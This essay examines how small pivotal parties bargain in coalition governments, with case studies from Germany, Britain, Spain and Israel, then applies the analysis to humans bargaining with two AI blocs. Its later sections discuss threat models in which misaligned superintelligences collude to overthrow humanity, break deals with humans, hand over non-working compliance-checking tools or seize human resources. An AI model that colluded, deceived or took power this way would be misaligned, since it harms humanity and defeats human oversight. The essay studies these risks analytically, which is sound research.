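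The first method usually places parties and governments on a scale from −100 (entirely left-wing) to 100 (entirely right-wing), based on the statements in their programmes. The government's position is then an average of its members' positions, weighted by their influence:

government's position = A's weight × A's position + C's weight × C's position

Suppose party A's policy position is 10 and party C's is −30. If influence follows seats, C's weight is 18% and the government's position is about 3. If the two parties have equal influence, it is −10, much closer to what C wants.

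### Party size and the government's programme

Albarello (2024), in *Coalition policy in multiparty governments*, tested whether parties' influence on policy is proportional to their seats, as political scientists often assume and as is roughly true of posts. He studied 107 coalition governments in nine Western European countries from 1945 to 1998. His model raises each party's seats to a power, as Martin and Vanberg's log-ratio model does for posts, where they estimated the power at 0.71. For influence on policy, Albarello could rule out a power of 1, which would make it proportional to seats, but not a power of 0, which would make it equal for all partners.

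Earlier studies had found that governments' positions correlated with the seat-weighted average of their member parties' positions. As with posts, this correlation doesn't prove that parties have influence in proportion to their seats. It would also appear if all the parties in a government had equal influence, because the simple average and the seat-weighted average tend to move together.

Albarello also found moderate evidence that parties have extra influence if they lead the government or are close to the political centre of parliament, so his result doesn't prove that C has as much influence as A. In his example of two equally large parties, one at the centre and the other 20 points to its left, the central party has a weight of 86% if it leads the government and 21% if it doesn't. These figures imply that the leading party would have a weight of about 83% if both parties were equally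 far from the centre.

| Assumption | C's weight in a government led by A | Government's position if A is at 10 and C at −30 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence follows seats | 18% | 3 |
| All partners have equal influence | 50% | −10 |
| The leading party has extra influence and size has no separate effect | 17% | 3 |

The last row assumes that C gains nothing from being small. In some versions of Albarello's model, smaller parties had slightly more influence than larger ones once he accounted for who led the government. That would raise C's weight, but the estimates are too uncertain to show where it falls between 17% and 50%.

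Power indices and voting weights did not predict governments' positions any better than these simpler measures. If small pivotal parties regularly took their reward in policy instead of posts, the indices and weights should have improved the predictions. But the left-right scale could miss a reward on a single issue, because it combines everything in a programme.

A small partner also needs ministers from other parties to carry out the agreed policy. Martin and Vanberg (2020) describe the argument that policy will be a compromise where institutions can enforce the coalition's bargains, and that otherwise ministers will follow their own party's preferences. If C held only three of the twelve ministries and nothing constrained A's ministers, a favourable coalition agreement might be worth little to C. In *Parties and Policymaking in Multiparty Governments*, Martin and Vanberg (2018) used more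 than 1,000 government bills to compare the influence of ministers, the centre of parliament and the coalition's compromise. They found that ministers moved policy very little from the compromise.

### Pledges and budget measures

The largest comparison of election pledges has less favorable results for small partners. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) checked 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in twelve countries. Parties that governed alone were the most likely to keep their pledges. In coalitions, a pledge was more likely to be kept if it came from the prime minister's party or if another governing party had made a similar one. The ideological distance between the partners made no clear difference.

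A junior partner can fulfil a smaller share of its pledges than the prime minister's party and still have much more influence than is proportional to its seats. Suppose A fulfils 60% of its pledges and C fulfils 45%. C's rate is then 45 ÷ (45 + 60), or 43%, of the two parties' combined rates, although C contributes only 18% of the seats. When Albarello applied this kind of measure to 32 governing parties, he again found that influence was not proportional to seats. But parties choose what to promise, so a high rate may only mean that a party made easy promises.

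Dutch budget data avoid some of these problems. An independent government bureau, the CPB, estimates the cost of each measure in the parties' manifestos and in the coalition agreement. In the five agreements reached between 2006 and 2022, a party that brought half of the coalition's seats had about the same proportion of its proposals accepted as one that brought less than a tenth. Ministries in the same governments followed seats fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79, whereas the correlation between seats and the proportion of proposals accepted was only 0.27.

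Support from the other partners best predicted whether a party's proposal entered the coalition agreement. A proposal had about a one in four chance if no other coalition party had made a similar one, and a three in four chance if they all had. Small parties therefore got many of their proposals accepted because their partners already agreed with them.

The remaining one in four are more likely to be concessions. But every party in these five agreements was pivotal, so there are no unneeded partners to compare them with. Large and small parties may have had similar success because they were equally able to bring down the government, or because this happens in any coalition whose members take joint responsibility for policy.

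### Exchange without leverage

A small party may also get a law because it cares about the subject much more than its partner does. Suppose C has three of the twelve posts and A has the other nine. C wants a law that it values as much as three posts, and A dislikes the law as much as losing half a post. If C gives A one post in return for the law, both parties are better off. C has two posts and a law worth three, for a total of five instead of three. A has ten posts, less half a post for the law it dislikes, for a total of 9.5 instead of nine.

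C's bargaining power affects how much it gives up to get the law. It might keep all three posts if its position is strong, or give up two if it is weak and still be better off than before. The same law passes either way, so researchers can't tell from the law alone whether C had leverage. They would also need to know what C gave up and how much A disliked the law.

This kind of exchange can produce laws that most of parliament opposes. If only C's ten members want a law, A can provide the other 45 votes in return for C's support on something else, and the law passes 55 to 45. Willumsen and Otjes (2024), in *Coalition government, frustrated majorities, and minority rule*, argue that coalition agreements can lead to minority rule in this way. They also point out that such agreements can block changes that a majority in parliament supports.

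Exchange across issues seems to be less common than this logic suggests. In the Dutch agreements, a proposal's chance of acceptance was about 38% when the party emphasised the subject much less than its partners did, and about 50% when it emphasised the subject much more. This effect disappeared in many versions of the analysis. In three Finnish coalition agreements, a party's pledges were more likely to succeed on subjects it emphasised, especially if its partners emphasised them about equally. If parties mainly traded issues, they should have done best on subjects their partners cared little about.

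The order of negotiations may also matter. Cutler and colleagues suggest that parties usually divide the posts after the much harder bargaining over policy. If so, C may have used most of its bargaining power before the parties discuss ministries. A proportional division of posts would show little about how well C did overall, particularly if the parties also kept the visible split proportional to satisfy their voters.

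### When a threat to leave affects policy

The clearest evidence that bargaining power affects policy comes from changes during a government's term. The Hertie School's *Who gets what and when in coalition governments* describes how Mark Kayser and Jochen Rehmert used opinion polls to estimate each party's chance of entering the next government. They estimated the probability of every possible coalition, then added up the probabilities of those that included the party. Adding up only those that also exclude a particular partner gives the party's chance of governing without that partner. If the three pairs of A, B and C were equally likely, C's chance of governing without A would be one in three.

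A party can gain or lose an alternative coalition when another party's support changes, even if its own support stays the same. Kayser and Rehmert's monthly estimates for 21 democracies can therefore distinguish a party's bargaining position from its popularity.

Estimates of parties' chances of entering the next government predicted policy where polls and seats didn't. Government spending tended to fall, relative to the year before, when the finance minister's party became more likely to enter the next government. The predicted fall was 1.6 percentage points of GDP if the party's chance rose from zero to certainty, while a more realistic rise of 20 percentage points would imply a fall of about 0.3 points. Environmental policy became stricter when green parties became more likely to govern, even if they were in opposition. Larger parties may adopt some of a potential partner's policies to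 prepare for a future coalition.

The underlying model correctly predicted only about 48% of the coalition governments that the researchers had held back for testing, though it was much better at predicting which parties would govern. The results are also correlations, so something else could have affected both a party's prospects and government policy. But unlike a comparison of seats and manifestos, they link a party's alternatives to what governments later did.

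### The German Free Democrats

The German parliament elected in 1980 closely resembled the 45–45–10 legislature. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party had 226 of the 497 voting seats, the Social Democrats had 218, and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) had 53. The FDP governed with the Social Democrats until 1982, when it changed sides and helped make the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl chancellor.

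The FDP got four of the seventeen cabinet posts, or 24%, both with the Social Democrats and then with Kohl, while contributing 20% of the seats in the first government and 19% in the second. Being able to govern with either side therefore didn't bring it close to half the cabinet. Switching partners did help it change economic policy. Its economics minister, Otto Graf Lambsdorff, had called for lower business taxes and cuts in social spending, which the Social Democrats would not accept. Kohl's government moved in that direction. Voters punished the FDP at the 1983 election, when its share of the vote fell from 10.6% to 7%.

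The FDP had far less leverage after the 2009 election, although it entered government again with almost 15% of the vote. Within about a year, its support in the polls had fallen to 5%, while the opposition Greens had risen from 11% to 18%. The Christian Democrats could now expect to form a future government with the Greens, and the FDP had no comparable alternative. In 2011, the government decided to close Germany's nuclear power stations sooner than planned, against the FDP's wishes. Kayser attributes this partly to the FDP's weak position, according to the Hertie School. But the decision also followed the Fukushima nuclear accident, which might have changed German policy regardless of the polls.

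In 2021 the FDP joined the Social Democrats and Greens, bringing 22% of the coalition's seats and again getting four of seventeen posts, including the finance ministry. The coalition agreement also ruled out a general speed limit on motorways and promised to return to the constitutional limit on borrowing in 2023. The government never introduced the speed limit, but it suspended the borrowing limit again for 2023 after a court ruling upset its budget plans.

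The coalition collapsed in November 2024, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed the FDP's finance minister in a dispute over the budget. The party lost all its seats in February 2025. The next month, the other main parties relaxed the borrowing limit in a final session of the old parliament. The FDP had been able to delay this change only while its partners needed its votes.

### Votes in return for money or laws

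Britain's 2017 election left the Conservatives with 317 of the 650 seats, so they turned to the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), a Northern Irish party with ten. The DUP took no ministries. In an agreement signed that June, it promised to support the government on confidence votes, budgets and Brexit legislation. In return, Northern Ireland would get an extra £1 billion, including £400 million for infrastructure and £150 million for broadband. The Conservatives also agreed to keep guarantees on pensions and winter fuel payments that they had planned to weaken.

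Neither the DUP nor the Conservatives had a good alternative, since the DUP did not want to put Labour in office and the Conservatives had no other willing partner. The money came to about £530 per person in Northern Ireland but only roughly an eighth of one percent of one year's British public spending, so it was a cheap concession for the Conservatives regardless of how much leverage the DUP had.

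The government paid the money in stages, including £410 million in Northern Ireland's budget for 2018–19. The DUP did much worse on Brexit. It helped defeat Theresa May's withdrawal agreement, but her successor, Boris Johnson, accepted checks on goods moving from Great Britain to Northern Ireland, which the DUP also opposed. After Johnson won a majority in December 2019, he no longer needed the DUP's votes.

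The Catalan separatist party Junts won seven of the 350 seats in Spain's 2023 election. It obtained a promise from the Socialists, who had publicly rejected the idea, of an amnesty for people facing charges over the Catalan independence campaign. That November, after making the promise, the Socialist prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, won another term by 179 votes to 171. If Junts had voted against him, he would have lost by 172 to 178.

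Three other regional parties, with seven, six and five seats, could each have defeated Sánchez by voting against him. One of them, the Catalan party ERC, wanted an amnesty too. Seat numbers alone therefore can't explain Junts's influence. The amnesty was unusually important to Junts because its leader, Carles Puigdemont, had lived abroad since 2017 to avoid prosecution. The Socialists had opposed an amnesty before the election, so it is a better example of leverage than the DUP's money.

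The amnesty law that parliament passed in May 2024 ended many prosecutions, but that July Spain's Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover the embezzlement charges against Puigdemont. The Constitutional Court upheld most of the law in June 2025, but Puigdemont was still abroad when Junts broke with the Socialists that October. Junts could get the government to pass the law, but neither the party nor the government could make the courts apply it as Junts wanted.

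Israel's two ultra-Orthodox parties have a longer record of obtaining money from coalition partners. After the 2022 election, Shas had 11 seats and United Torah Judaism had seven in Benjamin Netanyahu's 64-seat coalition. A majority requires 61, so either party could end the coalition's majority by leaving. The two parties were hard to replace because most of the opposition refused to serve under Netanyahu. The two-year budget passed in May 2023 set aside about 13.7 billion shekels, or about 1.4% of the total, for the coalition partners' priorities, including ultra-Orthodox schools and religious students. Some of this money went to other parties' projects.

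The ultra-Orthodox parties also wanted a law to exempt religious students from military service. They failed to get one before the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the government had to draft the students. United Torah Judaism left the government in July 2025, and Shas's ministers resigned soon afterwards. The two parties got money more easily than the exemption, which divided Netanyahu's own party and became more unpopular during the war in Gaza.

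### Why famous deals are a poor sample

These parties are well known because they obtained something striking. Suppose that 50 small parties are pivotal, and that five of them win an important law or a large sum while the other 45 gain roughly in proportion to their seats. A list of the best-known deals would contain only the five successes, so small pivotal parties would appear to succeed every time instead of one time in ten. A fair test has to select parties by their position in parliament before looking at what they gained.

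According to *Coalition Policy Perception*, voters expect larger and more centrist parties to have more influence on policy, but they also expect small coalition partners to have more influence than their size would suggest. They may be right, or they may be generalizing from the few small parties that dominated the news.

A list of famous deals also leaves out concessions that nobody noticed. Dutch News' *Work is only just starting now for the new Dutch government* (2026) describes a minority cabinet that needs opposition votes to pass legislation and treats its coalition agreement as a starting point for negotiation. Jesse Klaver, leader of the opposition alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, demanded a "fundamental change of course" in return for support and criticised planned cuts to healthcare and social security. If such a party succeeds, its gain may be a cancelled cut or a few changed lines in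 a bill.

Statistical studies can also miss these gains. Albarello found no sign that parties supporting a government from outside the cabinet influenced its programme, but a government usually announces its programme at the start of its term, before negotiating many of its laws. Even the DUP's £1 billion would barely have changed the government's position on a left-right scale, because spending on broadband in one region is a poor guide to the rest of its policy.

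Accounts of famous deals also tend to stop before the next election. New Zealand First governed with Labour from 2017 and lost all nine of its seats in 2020, while Labour won a majority of its own (*Coalition government and the electoral consequences of legislative organization*, 2025). But some small parties gain votes after joining a coalition. Petrov (2026), in *Small parties and party coalitions in Europe*, studied elections in twelve European countries from 2008 to 2025 and found that green and radical-left parties were more likely to do so than right-wing or left-liberal ones. Petrov suggests that small parties do better if their voters share a firm ideology but accept compromise, and worse if they depend on protest votes.

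## What a small human party could obtain from AI blocs

If two groups of AI systems were evenly matched, humans might be able to decide which one prevails and demand concessions in return. In bargaining models of the 45–45–10 legislature, a human party in C's position would get a third or half of the gains from a deal, while evidence from real cabinets suggests about a quarter. These figures assume that a bloc needs human consent to prevail. If the two blocs can reach a deal without humans, or if one of them would do almost as well alone, the human share could be close to zero. Nobody has observed a negotiation of this kind, so any prediction about it has to be inferred from cabinets, mathematical models and small experiments.

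### Two AI blocs and humans in the middle

Suppose A and B are now AI blocs, each a group of AI systems that bargains as one party, and C is the human party. Seats stand for whatever decides who prevails, such as computing power, money or votes in a shared institution. A and B have 45 seats each and C has 10, so any two can still outweigh the third.

The AI researchers Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) use almost the same example in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats and expect the smallest party to control far more than 2% of the budget. The cabinet evidence supports a smaller advantage. Martin and Vanberg's log-ratio slope would give such a party about 9% of the posts in a government with one of the larger parties, which is more than twice its share of the coalition's seats but far less than half of the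 posts.

A reader writing as GideonF made a similar argument about AI in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which discusses a scenario where AI systems overthrow humanity. GideonF suggested that one *misaligned* AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what humans want, might make a deal with humanity against its rivals. With human help, it could end up with 80% of all future resources and leave humans 20%, whereas sharing them among three AIs would leave it with a third.

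Gamson's reasoning implies that each bloc does better with humans than with its rival as long as humans ask only for a proportional share, because they would take less than the rival would. The table shows what humans might get in the running example.

| Situation | Human share |
|---|---|
| The AI blocs ally, or one outweighs everyone else | 0% |
| One bloc and humans share in proportion to resources | 18% |
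| They share as parties do in real cabinets | 21–28% |
| Humans accept a single offer (basic Baron-Ferejohn model) | 33% |
| The blocs and humans make competing demands (Morelli's model) | 50% |

The last four rows apply only if humans are part of the winning coalition. In the Baron-Ferejohn model with equal chances of proposing, the two blocs could govern together a third of the time and leave humans with nothing. An opposition party can try again after the next election, so its average share over many governments matters, but a human party left out of government once might not get a second chance.

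Humans are also pivotal only while the gap between the blocs is smaller than the human party's weight. If A grew to 56 units and B shrank to 34, A would outweigh the other two together, and humans, still with 10 units, would become a dummy party.

### Whether the blocs would settle between themselves

In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences (AIs far more capable than humans) would probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". When GideonF objected, Finnveden agreed this wasn't certain, but doubted that humanity would credibly offer an AI a large fraction of all future resources.

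*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* explains why rivals might ally with each other rather than with a weaker third party. It compares humans to a pre-industrial tribe that two hostile colonial powers have just discovered. The tribe offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. But that power meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe. The rival learns of the plan and makes a better offer, and the two divide the territory. They can reach this deal despite their hostility because they can negotiate faster and in more detail with each other than with the tribe.

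In the Baron-Ferejohn model, negotiating faster would correspond to proposing more often. C received only 13% as a partner when it proposed 3% of the time and each round of delay reduced the prize's value by a tenth. If AI blocs could exchange a thousand offers in the time humans took to consider one, humans would propose even more rarely. Whether this lowered their share would depend on how much value the prize lost with each failed round, and it might lose almost none in a round that lasted a second.

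The same essay argues that AI systems may be able to guarantee a bargain in ways that humans can't. They could jointly build a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own, then hand all their resources to it. Humans could safely join only if they could specify their values precisely and check that the successor had them. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Thane Ruthenis makes the related objection that humans can't verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence, so it would break the deal once they were no longer useful. If humans asked it for tools to check its compliance, it could supply ones that didn't work.

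One reply to the essay disputes its history, pointing out that colonial powers often fought each other and that some Native American peoples, such as the Cherokee, did much better than others, such as the Susquehannock and the Pequot, perhaps partly because of the allies they chose. The reply also suggests that AI systems that care somewhat about humans would naturally form a coalition with them against the other AI systems. In response, the essayist asks how often colonised peoples ended up better off for playing both sides. Neither side counts cases, so the exchange shows that the outcome can vary but not how likely each outcome is.

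More general appeals to history face the same difficulty. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that agents with conflicting goals have often reached outcomes short of catastrophe, both among humans and between species. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) in effect replies that such outcomes depend on a balance of power. It compares AI instead to an invasive species, because developers design AI to do what humans now do. Both papers accept that evenly matched parties can avoid catastrophe, but they disagree about whether humans would be evenly matched with AI.

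The blocs might not unite, partly because the weaker one could lose voting power if the human party disappeared. Suppose A has 46 units of voting weight, B has 44 and humans have 10. No party has a majority, but any two can form one, so B is as powerful as A. If the blocs eliminate the human party and take nothing from it, A has 46 of the remaining 90 units and can outvote B on everything. B therefore has a reason to keep the human party, unless it trusts A or has a way to bind it. A jointly built successor would remove that reason by settling the division between the blocs in advance.

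A balance of power also fails if the parties meant to check each other can collude. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that the US constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post notes that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. Similar systems may find it easier to predict and trust one another, in which case the number of companies is a poor guide to the number of independent bargainers.

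### Which causes of proportional sharing would carry over

Even if a bloc needed humans, it might not divide the gains as parties divide a cabinet. Everyone can count a party's seats, and nobody can create more of them between elections, whereas an AI bloc can acquire more computers and run more copies of itself. Suppose each bloc grows from 45 units to 450 while humans stay at 10. In a deal with one bloc, the proportional share for humans would fall from 18% to about 2% (10 ÷ 460). Martin and Vanberg's slope would give them 6% if the pattern in European cabinets held for such unequal partners.

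The bargaining models still predict a share of a third or a half for humans, because any two of the three parties still outweigh the other. But humans would now be pivotal only if the blocs were within 10 units of each other, or just over 1% of the 910 total. Humans would therefore get a shrinking share if payoffs followed resources, and a large share that they could lose suddenly if payoffs followed bargaining power.

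AI systems learn from human writing, so they could pick up a shared human convention for dividing posts, but it is hard to say which one. European parties divide posts roughly by seats, while students in the laboratory moved close to equal shares regardless of their votes. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents built on language models took account of one another's payoffs. Similar agents tended towards the outcome with the highest total payoff, but very unequal agents did not reach it. The games involved no voting, but they suggest that AI systems may show the least consideration for others when the agents are very unequal, as a small human party and an AI bloc would be.

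AI blocs have no obvious equivalent of the voters who count ministries in Martin and Vanberg's theory. A bloc without such supporters would have no reason to make extra concessions to get something just because it is easy to count. Humans might then get more of what is easy to count and less of everything else, with the overall value of the deal unchanged.

Of these causes, factions within the large party are the most likely to disappear with AI blocs. In Cox's model, such factions can block a deal, so they can demand posts in return for their support. If an AI bloc consisted of copies of one system that always acted together, it would count as a single bargainer, and the human party would get half under the Nash bargaining solution. This helps humans only if the bloc needs their consent. A bloc without factions can also make and keep an agreement with the other bloc more easily, which would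 leave humans with nothing.

Humans are divided into groups, and their total share depends on whether an AI bloc needs all of the groups or only one. Suppose a bloc can achieve nothing unless three separate human groups consent. The bloc and the three groups can each block the deal, so each gets a quarter and humans get 75% in total. If the bloc needs only one of the three, they compete to be chosen. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows that identical groups then undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Whoever controlled something scarce, such as the supply of advanced chips, would gain bargaining power, but other humans might not.

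A small coalition partner also keeps its power after the deal, because it can still bring down the government. Humans would need something similar, such as continued control over electricity or chips. If they handed over their resources in return for promises, they would be worse off than a president's coalition partner. A president can stay in office without a coalition but still needs votes to pass laws.

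A small human party might do better by agreeing terms before anyone knows which bloc will be stronger, as parties do in a pre-election pact. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this argument about the United States and China. Each might value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of having everything, so both could gain from promising to share. Once one has won, it no longer has a reason to make such a promise and may have no reason to keep one, so the pact has to be binding. Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion about deals with AI and recommends creating the means of enforcement while humans can still halt AI development. If they wait, the AI's greater bargaining power will also shape the terms of enforcement.

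### When a bloc can do well alone

Real parties get no ministries if they stay out of government. An AI bloc that failed to reach a deal might keep its computers, factories and money. Under the Nash solution, the bloc would receive the value of this *outside option* before the two sides split the rest. If a bloc could secure 0.6 of all the resources alone and humans could secure nothing, then

human share = (1 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.2

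and the bloc gets 0.8. With no outside option on either side, humans would have had half. Their share falls below the proportional 18% once the bloc can secure more than about 0.64 without them.

Mohseni builds a fuller model of the same idea, in which an AI's *independence* is the fraction of its productivity it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. An AI that doesn't care about humans will never give them more than their cooperation adds. If its independence is 0.6, cooperation adds 0.4, so the most it would give them is 40%. Two rival AIs competing for human cooperation would raise their offers to that limit.

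The table compares the case of one AI bloc with the case of two rival blocs. It uses a simplified version of the model in which both sides have equal bargaining power, and humans value every unit of resources equally and have nothing without a deal.

| AI's independence from humans | Human share with one bloc | Human share with two blocs bidding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 40% |
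| 0.9 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Competition doubles the human share in this version, which is the model's strongest support for playing the blocs against each other. The bidders can't ally with each other here, so humans may get more than half, unlike C in the running example. But if the original share is small, doubling it still leaves it small, and competition gains humans nothing once AI no longer needs their cooperation. Mohseni adds that AIs copied from one model, or run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

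A small share could still be worth a lot in a much richer economy. Suppose that AI lets humans be as well off as they were before it with only 15% of the resources. In the simplified model, they would reach that level with one bloc if its independence was at most 0.7, and with two rival blocs if their independence was at most 0.85. Better technology could lower the 15% further, but it would not give an indifferent AI any reason to give humans even that smaller share once it no longer needed them.

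Humans may also begin with something that a bloc can take. Suppose that they hold 20% of the resources, the bloc holds 60%, and cooperation would create the other 20%. If each side keeps what it has when talks fail, the Nash solution gives humans 30%. If the bloc could instead seize the humans' 20%, it would have 80% without a deal and they would have nothing. The Nash solution would then give humans 10%, half of what they began with, although both sides would still prefer the deal to conflict. Mohseni distinguishes being better off than without a deal from being better off than before AI existed.

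Humans would get a larger share if they could cause damage. If the bloc would lose 30 points by fighting over those resources, its outside option would be 50% and humans would get 25%. This leverage can also disappear as AI improves, because a loss that is large for today's systems might be trivial for a bloc ten times as productive.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic, even about AIs that no human government can punish. In one of his models, humans who lose too much can move part of their production to a rival superintelligence. The local one must choose between taking everything now and taking less each period so that they stay. It prefers to take less if

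discount factor × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gains by taking everything in the first period, s is what it gets in each later period after humans leave, and T is what it gets in each period if it takes less. If S is 10, s is 2 and T is 6, the condition becomes 8 × discount factor ≥ 4, so the AI does at least as well by taking less if it is patient enough to have a discount factor of at least 0.5.

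If the superintelligences collude, humans have no rival AI to turn to. In Thompson's next model, a patient AI still leaves humans enough to keep producing, because otherwise it would have less to take later. In the last model, the AI has only one opportunity to take what humans make. Humans can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves unless the AI pays in advance, and a sufficiently patient AI will pay. Thompson finds that humans do worse in each successive model but still avoid the worst outcome.

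All three forms of protection require human output to be worth having. Thompson argues that it would be, because even an AI that was better at everything might leave some work to humans and use its own computing power for more valuable tasks. Mohseni accepts that this would keep the AI's independence below 1, but points out that human work must also be worth more than what additional AI could produce with the land, energy and materials that support human workers. They disagree more about how useful humans will remain than about the logic of bargaining.

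Giving AI systems legal rights doesn't remove the problem. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems make contracts and own property, so that humans and AI systems could both gain from repeated trade. In the discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a co-author of the proposal conceded that conditions might change until trade no longer benefited both sides. Humans would then have to rely on AI systems that valued human welfare for its own sake, or on laws that someone else was willing and able to enforce.

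### Bargaining experiments with AI agents

Researchers have let AI agents divide rewards among themselves, but no experiment has closely resembled the 45–45–10 case. Bachrach and colleagues trained five agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward. Each agent had a weight, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15 to win the prize. In one game, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the prize. If any member of the team refused, either another randomly chosen agent made a proposal or the game ended and no one got anything.

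The agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values, the same measure as the Shapley-Shubik index. They learned this from experience, without being told to divide the prize according to power. Where some agents were much stronger or weaker than the rest, the divisions were more equal than the index predicted, and showing the agents everyone's Shapley value did not remove this gap. Human players in the laboratory also gave proposers a smaller advantage than theory implied, but the similarity may be a coincidence.

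Bachrach and colleagues also replaced one agent with a simple program that sought a share proportional to its weight. It won 17.8% of the prize on average, compared with 20.3% for a trained agent in the same position. This difference is weak evidence against proportional demands, because the program also chose its teams at random and accepted an offer that exactly met its target only half the time. A similar program that based its target on Shapley values won 18.5%. Only the 0.7-percentage-point gap between the two programs can reflect the choice between weight and power.

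The agents' weights averaged about six and rarely differed much, so the experiment hardly tests what happens to a small pivotal player. A second version, in which agents moved around a grid and had to meet in the same area to form a team, is more relevant to the worry that humans would negotiate too slowly. The share of the agent with the most weight dropped significantly as its starting position moved further from the meeting areas, because the others had time to agree without it.

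Work with language models has mostly addressed other questions. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) gave self-interested agents a procedure for sharing rewards by their Shapley values, so it can't show whether they would have chosen that rule themselves. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that there is little research on coalitions among such agents, and it describes the agents by their capabilities, not their votes.

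The most relevant language-model experiment is Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026). A single model played all three representatives, each with one vote and instructions to get the best result for its own group. In 12 games with conflicting interests, GPT-4.1 chose from eight plans, exactly one of which would have made all three groups better off. Ali ran each game twice under each voting rule, with and without the representatives' messages.

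Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 final offers passed, and every one left a group worse off than if the vote had failed. When all three groups had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited every group. If humans were the third group, majority rule would expose them to a deal between the other two. A veto would protect them from losses but usually bring them no gain.

Ali then ran 60 new games with a Qwen model to examine why so few good deals passed under unanimity. In one game, a failed vote would leave the first group with 41 points and the other two with 42 each. The second group's representative requested a plan that would raise these totals to 51, 58 and 60. But only the first group's representative could put a plan to the vote, and it chose one that gave its group 77 points, the second group 33 and the third 71. The second group's representative blocked this plan, so the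 groups got 41, 42 and 42 points.

The representative whose group stood to lose asked for a plan that helped everyone in all 60 games, but only six games ended in such a deal. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened representative rejected all 83 that would have hurt its group.

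In these games, a party whose vote was necessary to a deal did not always get a good offer, because the proposer often failed to account for that party's veto. More capable AI systems might make that mistake less often, which would help a human party that had a veto. They might also be better at finding deals that left humans out. The three votes were equal and the same model played every role, so the results can't show how an AI bloc would treat a partner with far fewer resources.

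People's limited foresight may currently protect weak partners. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which three people bargained under majority rule for one, two or three rounds. The first proposer's share fell as the number of rounds rose, although in theory players can reduce a longer game to a single round by working backwards from the end. Proposers seemed to find it harder to identify and exploit a partner who felt weak in longer games. AI blocs that could work backwards through many rounds might not have this difficulty. If they also knew who would propose next, they could come closer to the prediction of Ali, Bernheim and Fan, in which the first proposer keeps everything and its small partner still votes for the deal.
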